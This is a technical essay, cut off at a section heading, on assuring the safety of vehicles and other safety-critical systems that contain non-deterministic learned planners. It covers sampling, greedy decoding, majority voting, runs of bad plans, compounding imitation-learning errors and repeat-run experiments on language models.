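# Safety assurance for safety-critical systems with non-deterministic learned components

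## Safety assurance and the sources of randomness in learned components

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is applied to aircraft, nuclear shutdown systems, medical devices and other safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Engineers developed its methods for parts that somebody had designed and could explain. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Some learned components add a further complication because they are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for the same input. Examples are language models, which generate text, and diffusion models, which generate images or movements by removing noise from a random start.

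A vehicle might run a learned planner ten times a second, or 36,000 times in an hour of driving. Each time, the planner receives a description of the scene and returns a path for the next few seconds, but the vehicle follows only the first tenth of a second of that path before the planner replaces it. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the situation for the next decision.

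### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. If the planner's path takes the vehicle over the centre line, the vehicle is in a hazardous state, even if the oncoming lane is empty and the next path steers back. Severity is the degree of harm that could follow, from a scraped door to a head-on collision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines risk as the "combination of the likelihood of harm and the severity of that harm". The same planner error therefore carries a different risk on a motorway than in a car park at walking pace.

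No vehicle has zero risk, so engineers set a tolerable failure rate, the highest rate of dangerous failure they will accept for a given severity. In aviation, a "minor" failure, such as one that causes passengers some discomfort or gives the crew slightly more work, has an accepted probability of one in a thousand per flight hour, according to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. For a catastrophic failure, the accepted probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive that second figure from the rule that nobody should expect such a failure in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, which comes to between 100 million and a billion flights.

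There is less agreement for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the American record of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles and consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At 25 miles an hour, a billion miles takes 40 million hours, so the target is $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. (They print $4 \times 10^{-7}$, apparently an arithmetic error.) They doubt that the public would accept even this, and say the usual aim is to be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers.

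The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from the University of York, define safety assurance as "justified confidence in safety". The justification is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy of claims. For a self-driving vehicle, the top claim might be that it will strike pedestrians less often than some stated rate on mapped city streets in daylight. Narrower claims would support this one, for instance that the planner's paths keep a minimum distance from people and that the brakes can stop the vehicle within that distance. The lowest claims rest directly on evidence such as test results, measurements and proofs. Even a good case for mapped city streets in daylight gives no support to driving on mountain roads in snow.

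### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers classify failures by cause as random or systematic. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the main international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from the physical degradation of hardware. Ladkin warns that this is not the statistician's sense of "random": "It means that your kit breaks." For example, nobody can predict the day a bearing in the vehicle's steering motor will wear out, but a manufacturer with thousands of motors in service can measure the failure rate, and an engineer can use that rate in a calculation.

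A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, or in how people build, install or operate the system, and it goes away only when somebody changes its cause. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, attributes such failures to a mistake, which may go unnoticed for years, and a condition that later triggers it. If the programmer of the vehicle's speed controller never allowed for roads steeper than 15 per cent, the vehicle will misbehave on every such hill. Replacing the computer will not help if the new one runs the same program. Adding a second computer with that program as a backup will not help either, since both will fail on the same hill. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.

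A systematic failure can look random from outside. If the vehicle meets a steep hill once every few months, at irregular intervals, its fault log will resemble that of a worn part. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that one can argue for calling such failures random when the trigger arrives at random. But once the conditions for a systematic failure hold, its probability is 1, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon.

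Under this scheme, ordinary software fails only systematically, because code does not wear out and a program in the same state with the same input always produces the same output. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, give this as the reason existing safety standards set no probability targets for software. The standards instead require a careful development process, with more care when the consequences of failure are more severe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classifies even a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment, as systematic, although it may seem random to a user.

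Specialists disagree about how to assess software that draws random numbers on purpose. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes to count its dangerous errors toward the limit on random failures, because the behaviour is probabilistic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and fails to uncover the design problems behind the failures. Kläs and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that the failures of a learned component are systematic, but they still want a probability target for it, since some faults will certainly remain and testers can estimate how often real use will trigger them.

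The middle position seems the easiest to defend. Chance determines when a model samples a bad output, but the output's probability comes from what the model learned in training. That probability will be much the same the next time the vehicle encounters the same scene.

### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary:

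$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t' \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how randomly the model picks. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores before exponentiation, so the highest-scoring option gets a larger share of the probability.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three tokens. The probabilities below follow from the example's scores.

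| Token | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

In the last step, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A different token early on can therefore change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal note that if an agent acts on the tokens, the difference can lead to a different action.

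Suppose the vehicle's planner is a language model whose three tokens stand for manoeuvres, the third being a swerve out of the lane. If the scores stayed the same from one decision to the next, the planner would choose the swerve about once a second at temperature 1 and about once every five seconds at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, so it would never swerve here because the swerve has the lowest score. If training had given the swerve the highest score in this scene, greedy decoding would choose it every time. Lowering the temperature makes the planner choose the highest-scoring manoeuvre more often, whether or not that manoeuvre is a good one.

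Two common refinements exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. At temperature 1, setting $k = 2$ or $p = 0.9$ would exclude the third token in the table.

Computers normally generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run repeats exactly if the seed, the model, the input, the sampling method and the numerical details of the computation all stay fixed, which helps an investigator who wants to replay an incident. Someone using a model on another party's server rarely controls all of these. Even at temperature zero, the answers can vary there because the number of other requests on the server alters the arithmetic, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating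 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains in detail. Safety depends on the behaviour that the rest of the vehicle has to deal with, so it makes sense to judge non-determinism from the position of the component's user.

### How a diffusion planner produces a path

A diffusion planner does not build its path piece by piece. It starts with a whole path made of noise and cleans it up. In the driving planner that Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, describe, a path $\tau$ is a list of future positions and headings. The planner first fills this list with Gaussian noise, that is, with independent random numbers from a bell curve. This is $\tau_T$, where $T$ is now the number of cleaning steps and has nothing to do with temperature. At each step $t$ a trained network looks at the noisy path $\tau_t$ and predicts the noise in it, $\hat\epsilon$. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate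 of the clean path:

$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{\tau_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and measures how much of the clean path survives at step $t$. It is near 0 at the noisy start and near 1 at the end. The first estimates are poor, so the planner does not jump straight to $\hat\tau_0$. It moves to a slightly less noisy path with the standard update rule, which *SinDDM* (2022), a paper on image generation, sets out in its general form:

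$$\tau_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t z$$

The *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) describe the rule as estimating the clean sample, stepping part of the way back towards the noisy one, and then adding fresh noise. The fresh noise is the term $\sigma_t z$, where $z$ is a new Gaussian draw at every step and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the noise. The $-\sigma_t^2$ under the square root offsets this added noise, so that the total noise still matches the schedule.

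If $\sigma_t$ is zero at every step, the last term vanishes and only the initial noise is random. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), which introduced this variant, describes sampling in this case as a fixed procedure from the initial noise to the finished sample. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) states that the initial noise uniquely determines the generated image. The same holds for a path once the scene is given.

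A "deterministic" diffusion planner may still behave non-deterministically in the vehicle. If it draws new starting noise for each of its ten requests a second, it could plan to pass a parked van on the left and, a tenth of a second later, on the right. To get the same path for the same scene, the designer must also fix the starting noise.

### Non-deterministic, unpredictable, sensitive and wrong

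These four words for learned components have different meanings, and each requires different evidence. One can easily apply to a component when another does not, but people often use them as if they meant about the same thing.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses "non-deterministic" to describe different outputs from two tests with identical input. This variation alone does no harm, as when a planner picks at random between two safe routes around a van.

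Whether a component is unpredictable depends on what an observer can work out in advance. The token sampler above is non-deterministic, but anyone with the table can predict its long-run frequencies very well. A deterministic component can be much harder to predict, because nobody knows which inputs will trigger its faults. The standard that Ladkin quotes also states that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures.

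A component is sensitive if a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. For example, a few pixels of glare might cause a deterministic network to classify a pedestrian as a shadow. This would look much like non-determinism to passengers, because the camera never records exactly the same image twice, but fixing the random seed would not prevent it.

And a component is wrong when its output is not the required one. Pai spells out how this combines with determinism. A trained network that no longer learns is a fixed function $f$, so it answers any particular input correctly every time or incorrectly every time. It still has a failure probability, because the inputs arrive with varying frequency:

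$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. All the chance in this formula lies in what the world presents to the network.

Pai's example is a warning system for aircraft on the ground, in which a network looks for no-entry signs in camera images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve successive images, and Pai allows the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more in twelve would be about 5 in 100,000, below the limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. But Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since successive images of the same sign look alike. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in all twelve. Pai therefore uses the independence assumption only to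 set the requirement, and insists that anyone checking the finished system must test it on realistic, correlated images.

A hallucination is a fluent but factually incorrect statement by a language model, and it can occur at any temperature, including zero. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign recogniser tested on public streets in Germany and later taken across the border into France. As a worst case, they assume that it fails on every input outside its intended setting, because nobody can test a representative sample of all such inputs. Diffusion planners are also vulnerable to distribution shift. Ku and Lyu note that in rare or unfamiliar traffic, such a planner can produce a physically plausible path that leads to a collision.

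## Theory: when randomness and severity turn a small error rate into a hazard

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that random components are especially dangerous in domains where failures can kill people. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) asks governments to forbid using generative AI to control or guide weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. Much of her argument rests on a chart of AI systems with two axes. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, which she measures by how likely a system is to give the same answer to the same input. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood that the system could severely injure or kill people if it does not work as intended.

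Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom of the chart. Some follow fixed lanes and others wander at random, but they are small and slow, so the difference hardly affects anyone's safety. Video game software that detects a player's pose is in the bottom right corner, since Cummings considers it highly non-deterministic but harmless. Self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are near the top right, and generative AI in weapons is in the top right corner. Without predictive models of hallucination and a new science of testing, she sees no place for generative AI "in any safety-critical system in general".

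Cummings also presents the opposing view, that learned systems mature only through real-world use. Developers learned how often self-driving cars brake for nonexistent objects only after they had data from real roads. She accepts this and asks for physical test ranges where such failures can appear under controlled conditions.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses the same chart to support a different policy. She now considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical, because the same AI can run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route, and she prefers strict governance and testing. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because the 2026 policy covers AI in general, while the 2025 proposal covered only generative AI, which Cummings still describes as highly unsuitable for weapons.

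In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) extend Cummings's argument to supply chains, hospitals, transport and power grids. They work in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources under constraints. They argue that a generative model learns to produce likely continuations of the patterns in its training data. But a power grid needs actions that never break certain rules, even in the rare case when several things go wrong at once, and training by imitation does not enforce those rules. They think this mismatch is worst when a system is both highly non-deterministic and highly safety-critical, because then "residual stochastic error becomes a systematic source of tail risk", the risk of rare but very bad outcomes.

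Their remedy starts with a different generator, called a flow model. It draws a random starting point $X_0$ and moves it along a learned velocity field $v$ until it becomes a finished output:

$$\frac{dX_t}{dt} = v(X_t, t)$$

A flow model, like a diffusion planner that adds no fresh noise, is random only in its starting point, so an investigator who has a record of that point can replay the output exactly. Dai and colleagues propose adding stress tests against the worst plausible conditions, and monitoring that switches the system to a conservative mode when something looks wrong. They offer this as a design pattern and do not claim that flow models perform better in practice.

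### What the horizontal axis measures

Cummings applies "non-deterministic" to every neural network, writing in the 2025 paper that a network's outputs will differ every time it runs, even with the same input. This is false of a trained network, such as the sign detector in Pai's aircraft example, as long as it runs with the same arithmetic and no random draws. Even in a language model, randomness enters only when the program picks a token. So the pose-reading software in the bottom right corner of the chart may well belong on the left.

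Most of the failures that Cummings describes were unforeseen but not necessarily random. A car that brakes for a shadow, for example, may brake for that shadow every time. In 2026 Cummings attributes such false detections to the "inherent non-determinism" of neural networks, but sensitivity to small changes in the image or training data with too few such shadows would explain them just as well. The chart makes more sense if the horizontal axis shows how poorly an observer can predict a system's errors. Cummings comes close to this reading when she suggests that the axis could use estimates of uncertainty instead, and her main demand, for models that predict hallucinations, also concerns predictability.

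The test scores she reported in 2025 are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, and not for its successors. GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts in one experiment, and planned routes with a success rate of 10.3% in another. In both papers she also writes that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and are small enough for a university laboratory to run. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, they were right between 94.8% and 96.4% of the time at the first attempt. These results make her claim about mathematics out of date, but they do little for the safety case. A model that scores 96.4% still gets about one problem in 28 wrong, while the target for cars in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation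 was one death in 40 million hours.

Dai and colleagues are more careful about determinism. They accept that a language model can be reproducible under fixed decoding and that diffusion models have deterministic versions. They also concede that determinism alone does not make a system safe, and that it can spread a mistake faster if the designer specified the wrong rules.

There is a further difficulty with flow models. Let $G$ be the whole deterministic procedure from starting point to path, $Z$ the random starting point, and $B$ the set of bad paths. Then

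$$\Pr(\text{bad path}) = \Pr\big(G(Z) \in B\big) = \Pr\big(Z \in G^{-1}(B)\big)$$

where $G^{-1}(B)$ is the set of starting points that lead to bad paths. If one starting point in a million does so, the planner returns a bad path once in a million calls, however deterministic the steps in between. If the designer fixes the starting point as well, the planner becomes repeatable, and so do its bad paths.

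One objection to diffusion in *Assured Autonomy* also seems to confuse the model's intermediate states with the vehicle's trajectory. Dai and colleagues object that a diffusion model passes through noisy intermediate states, whereas an operational system must stay safe along its entire trajectory. In a planner, though, the vehicle never executes those intermediate states, so only the finished path has to be safe. The same is true of a flow model's intermediate outputs. The paper's point about replay is stronger, since an engineer can diagnose a failure more easily after reproducing it.

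### Isolated bad plans and runs of bad plans

Whether a small error rate is dangerous depends heavily on how the errors are spread over time. Take again the vehicle whose planner runs 36,000 times an hour, and suppose that one plan in a million is bad. The vehicle will receive

$$36{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.036$$

bad plans an hour, or about one every 28 hours. It follows each plan for only a tenth of a second, so one bad plan barely moves it off course. Suppose that harm needs five bad plans in a row, which is half a second of bad driving. As an illustrative limit, allow $10^{-7}$ harmful episodes an hour.

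If the errors are independent, the chance that any five successive plans are all bad is $(10^{-6})^5 = 10^{-30}$. That gives about $3.6 \times 10^{-26}$ harmful episodes an hour, or effectively never.

Now suppose that the same number of bad plans come in runs of 50, perhaps because the planner misreads one kind of junction for the five seconds it takes to cross. The rate of harmful episodes is

$$\frac{0.036}{50} = 7.2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour}$$

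or one every 1,400 hours, which is 7,200 times the limit. An engineer who measured only the share of bad plans would find one in a million in both cases.

Most planners would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $p$ be the share of bad plans, $N$ the number of plans an hour, and $r$ the chance that the plan after a bad one is also bad. Runs of bad plans last $1/(1-r)$ plans on average, so $Np(1-r)$ runs start every hour. A run reaches five plans with probability $r^4$, so the rate of harmful episodes is $Np(1-r)r^4$ an hour.

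| Chance that a bad plan follows a bad plan | Average run | Harmful episodes per hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (independent) | 1 | $3.6 \times 10^{-26}$ | almost 0 |
| 0.04 | 1.04 | $8.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 11,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 29,000 |
| 0.98 | 50 | $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6,600 |

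The vehicle exceeds the limit once $r$ passes about 4%. At that level, about 92 out of 100 bad plans still have a good plan before and after them, so a tester reading a log might easily mistake the errors for independent ones. The rate falls again at the bottom of the table because longer runs each contain more bad plans, which leaves fewer runs. But five seconds of bad driving will probably do more damage than half a second.

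The calculation changes if a single bad output causes irreversible harm, as when a system fires a weapon or injects a drug, because every bad output is then a harmful event. At 36,000 such decisions an hour, the system would cause 0.036 harmful events an hour, 360,000 times the limit. Real systems take irreversible actions much less often. At one an hour, with the same error probability, the rate would be $10^{-6}$ an hour, ten times the limit, and spreading the errors out would not reduce it.

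### Sampling, greedy decoding and voting

One reason errors might come in runs, as in the first example, is that some inputs are harder than others, and the system may keep receiving a hard input for a while. Suppose a language model gives a one-token answer that is either right or wrong. It receives 1,000 different inputs, all equally often. Its probability of error is 0.01 on 900 of them, 0.3 on 80, and 0.6 on the other 20.

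If the program samples one answer each time, its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.045$$

or 4.5%. Greedy decoding takes the more probable answer, which is right on 980 inputs and wrong on 20. It more than halves the error rate, to 2%, but it is wrong on the same 20 inputs every time.

The program could also sample five answers and take the majority, which is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. The table gives the chance of error on each kind of input.

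| Method | 900 easy inputs | 80 harder inputs | 20 hardest inputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1% | 30% | 60% | 4.5% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.001% | 16% | 68% | 2.7% |
| Majority of 21 | almost 0 | 2.6% | 83% | 1.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.0% |

Voting lowers the error rate on inputs where the model is usually right and raises it on inputs where the model is usually wrong. As the number of votes grows, the majority converges on the greedy answer. With 21 votes, the error rate on the 20 hardest inputs rises from 60% to 83%, but a designer who sees only the last column would conclude that 21 votes are safest. If those 20 inputs include the most dangerous scenes, voting has made the vehicle less safe.

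The mathematics comes from an older question, whether several teams of programmers can make software safer by writing the same program separately and letting the copies vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written at NASA, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If input $x$ arrives with probability $Q(x)$, a majority vote among $N$ programs fails with probability

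$$P_N = \sum_x Q(x) \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\theta(x)^k\,\big(1-\theta(x)\big)^{N-k}$$

The inner sum is the chance that more than half of the programs fail on that input, and the outer sum averages this chance over inputs. The formula fits a language model even better than it fits programmers, because repeated samples from a model are independent given the input, while human teams may share textbooks or talk to one another. For a language model, $\theta(x)$ is the model's error probability on $x$.

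Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs chosen in this way fail independently only if $\theta(x)$ is the same for practically every input. For two programs, the chance that both fail is the average of $\theta(x)^2$, which equals the square of the average of $\theta$ plus its variance. In the example with 1,000 inputs, assuming independence would give a chance of $0.045^2$, or 0.2%, that two samples are both wrong. The true figure is 1.4%, seven times as high. With greedy decoding, a second copy of the same model fails whenever the first does, so it gives no protection.

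The error from assuming independence grows as the target gets stricter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the designer wants fewer than one failure in a billion. If programs failed independently, five would be enough. With the spread of difficulty they assume, the system needs seventeen. They chose that spread for illustration because nobody had measured a real one. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a later extension of their model, shows that programs written with different methods are less likely to fail together, but two samples from one language model lack that diversity.

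Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, rediscovered the effect in language models. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions, varied the number of votes, and found that accuracy often rose at first and then fell. More votes kept improving accuracy on easy questions and lowering it on hard ones. They define a hard question as one where some single wrong answer is more probable than the right one. This definition is useful when there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer will still win the vote if a model gives it only 40% of the time and its errors scatter over many different answers.

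In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models that do not use reasoning answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3% respectively, because a few questions gained a lot. An average can therefore improve while most individual cases get worse, although these proportions would not carry over to a system that is nearly always right, because the test used weak models on very hard questions.

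Newer reasoning models have fewer hard inputs, but their errors repeat more. Althoubi tested two models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the model got mostly wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But in all ten comparisons, when the model was wrong twice on the same problem, it was more likely to give the same wrong answer both times with reasoning on. For the larger model on the mathematics problems, the chance of a matching wrong answer rose from 30% to 49%. In a planner, this would mean fewer bad scenes but longer runs of the same mistake within each. The table of runs above shows that the longer runs could cancel the benefit of having fewer bad scenes.

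### How many errors the system can absorb

We can combine the two examples to compare a random planner with a deterministic one. Suppose each of the 1,000 inputs is a traffic scene that stays the same for five seconds, or 50 calls, and a wrong answer is a bad plan. (The error rates are far too high for a real vehicle, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The number of scenes that end in harm then depends on how many bad plans in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

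| Harm needs | Harmful scenes per 1,000, sampling | Harmful scenes per 1,000, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bad plan | 455 | 20 |
| 5 bad plans in a row | 23 | 20 |
| 10 bad plans in a row | 2 | 20 |

If one bad plan is enough to cause harm, sampling is much more dangerous than greedy decoding, because even a 1% error rate is likely to matter over 50 draws. If the vehicle can tolerate four bad plans in a row, the two methods are about equally safe. If it can tolerate nine, sampling is clearly safer, because a model with an error probability of 0.6 will usually produce a good plan within a second, while greedy decoding never produces one in the 20 hardest scenes.

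This counts against any general rule that deterministic components are safer, but it depends on the generous assumption that one good plan undoes the effect of the bad ones before it. A planner that alternates between passing a parked van on the left and on the right may hit the van even though both plans are good. Real scenes also change slightly between calls, so a greedy planner may stop repeating its mistake when the camera image shifts.

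### How errors compound in a closed loop

In a closed loop, unlike in the cases so far, errors affect later inputs. A planner that steers slightly wrong gets its next view of the road from a slightly wrong position, which its training data may never have included. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that in imitation learning, where a system learns from recordings of an expert, the extra loss from the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task.

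Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J(\hat\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $T$ is the number of decisions in the task. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured only in situations the expert encounters. The cost of each step is between 0 and 1.

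The bound grows with $T^2$ because the learner might make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with probability about $\varepsilon$ at each, and the mistake might affect up to $T$ steps. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, where a low $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee good performance, so the proof has to assume the full cost at every remaining step. For a ten-second merge onto a motorway, $T$ is 100. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the expected cost would rise by 0.01 if each mistake affected only one step, but the bound allows a rise of 1.

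This is a worst case, though some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as the next input. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when the previous output is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, rather than the single mistake one might expect from the 1% rate.

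Many tasks are more forgiving. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for systems that can recover. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If an expert driver could always correct the merge within five steps, $u$ would be about 5 and the bound would fall from 1 to 0.05. There is a condition, however. Here $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, including the ones its own mistakes cause. Ross and colleagues therefore propose a training method called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations that result, and adds the answers to the training data.

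Both bounds assume that each step costs at most 1, so a step in which the car hits a pedestrian can cost no more than one in which it jolts a passenger, unless the analyst scales the lesser costs down. If the analyst counts a collision as a million times worse than a jolt, the bound, measured in jolts, becomes a million times larger. The theorems also limit only the average cost, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. Dai and colleagues make the same criticism of average performance in general.

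Neither bound distinguishes between random and deterministic learners. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a case where the distinction matters and determinism is the worse choice. It studies systems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, where a learner can hardly ever match the expert exactly. Even if such a system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, a smooth, deterministic learner can make larger errors in operation than on its training data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

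The proof gives the learner two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth rule the learner adopts to imitate the expert destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then compound. Adding the same amount of random noise in every situation does not prevent this.

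This result need not hold for more complicated learners. Simchowitz and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated system built to be difficult. Errors compounded badly for an ordinary deterministic network. A diffusion model did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. All of them did worse than a controller that did nothing, which reflects how artificial the system was. Randomness alone cannot explain the advantage, because the proof also does not apply to deterministic learners whose behaviour can change abruptly. If the system is unstable to begin with, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns only from recordings.

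Theoretical results are more favorable for models that choose among a fixed set of tokens. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and others that the length of the task may have no adverse effect on imitation when the model is trained with the usual loss function for language models. A vision-language-action model that outputs actions as tokens might benefit from this. But the guarantee would be about how well the model imitates the expert's tokens, and an error that is small by that measure could still be large on the road.

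### Persistence, reversibility, exposure and shared causes

These results suggest a more detailed description than a chart with two axes. For each situation $x$, let $n(x)$ be the number of times an hour that the system enters it. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the component's errors there last long enough to create a hazard, and $h(x)$ the probability that the hazard leads to harm before anything corrects it. The rate of harm is then

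$$\lambda = \sum_x n(x)\,q(x)\,h(x)$$

Severity determines how small $\lambda$ has to be. Randomness mainly affects $q(x)$. For a greedy planner in an unchanging scene, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1. Sampling puts it somewhere in between, which helps in scenes where the model is usually wrong and hurts in scenes where it is usually right.

Persistence is part of $q(x)$, and it depends more on what the model has learned than on how the program samples tokens. Reversibility affects both $q(x)$ and $h(x)$. A vehicle with room to steer back can recover from many bad plans, but a system that has just released a weapon cannot undo the release by sampling again.

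Exposure, $n(x)$, explains why the same component can be acceptable in one place and not in another. Suppose a planner always fails at one type of roundabout, and one failure in 100 there causes harm. A delivery van that meets such a roundabout once in 1,000 hours would cause $10^{-5}$ harmful events an hour. A bus with the same planner, and so the same degree of randomness, would cause 0.02 an hour if its route crossed one twice an hour.

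Shared causes do not change the average error rate for a single vehicle, but they change how errors are distributed across a fleet and how much protection a backup provides. If a city puts up a new kind of temporary sign, 10,000 vehicles with the same model might pass it on the first morning. If the model misreads the sign with probability 0.6, sampling produces about 6,000 errors that morning, and greedy decoding produces 10,000. Worn bearings could cause as many failures in the long run, but those failures would be spread over months, so the operator could respond after the first few.

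The claim by Dai and colleagues therefore needs an extra condition. Random error becomes a systematic hazard when something makes it persist, or when a single error is enough to cause harm. A single error is enough whenever a weapon's shot depends on one output from generative AI, so Cummings has good reason to put such weapons in the worst category. A driving planner, by contrast, has ten chances a second to correct itself, and making it deterministic could cause it to fail every time in a few scenes.

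## Repeat-run experiments: how much outputs vary on the same input

The calculations in the previous section assumed an error probability for each input, which an experimenter can estimate by running the model repeatedly on that input. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-235B, a large language model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times, although greedy decoding should have given the same text every time.

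All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the answer gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true. The experiment measured variation in wording and did not check whether any of the 80 distinct texts contained a mistake. For safety, how often a repeated run changes a decision matters more than how often it changes the wording.

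### Why greedy decoding still varies

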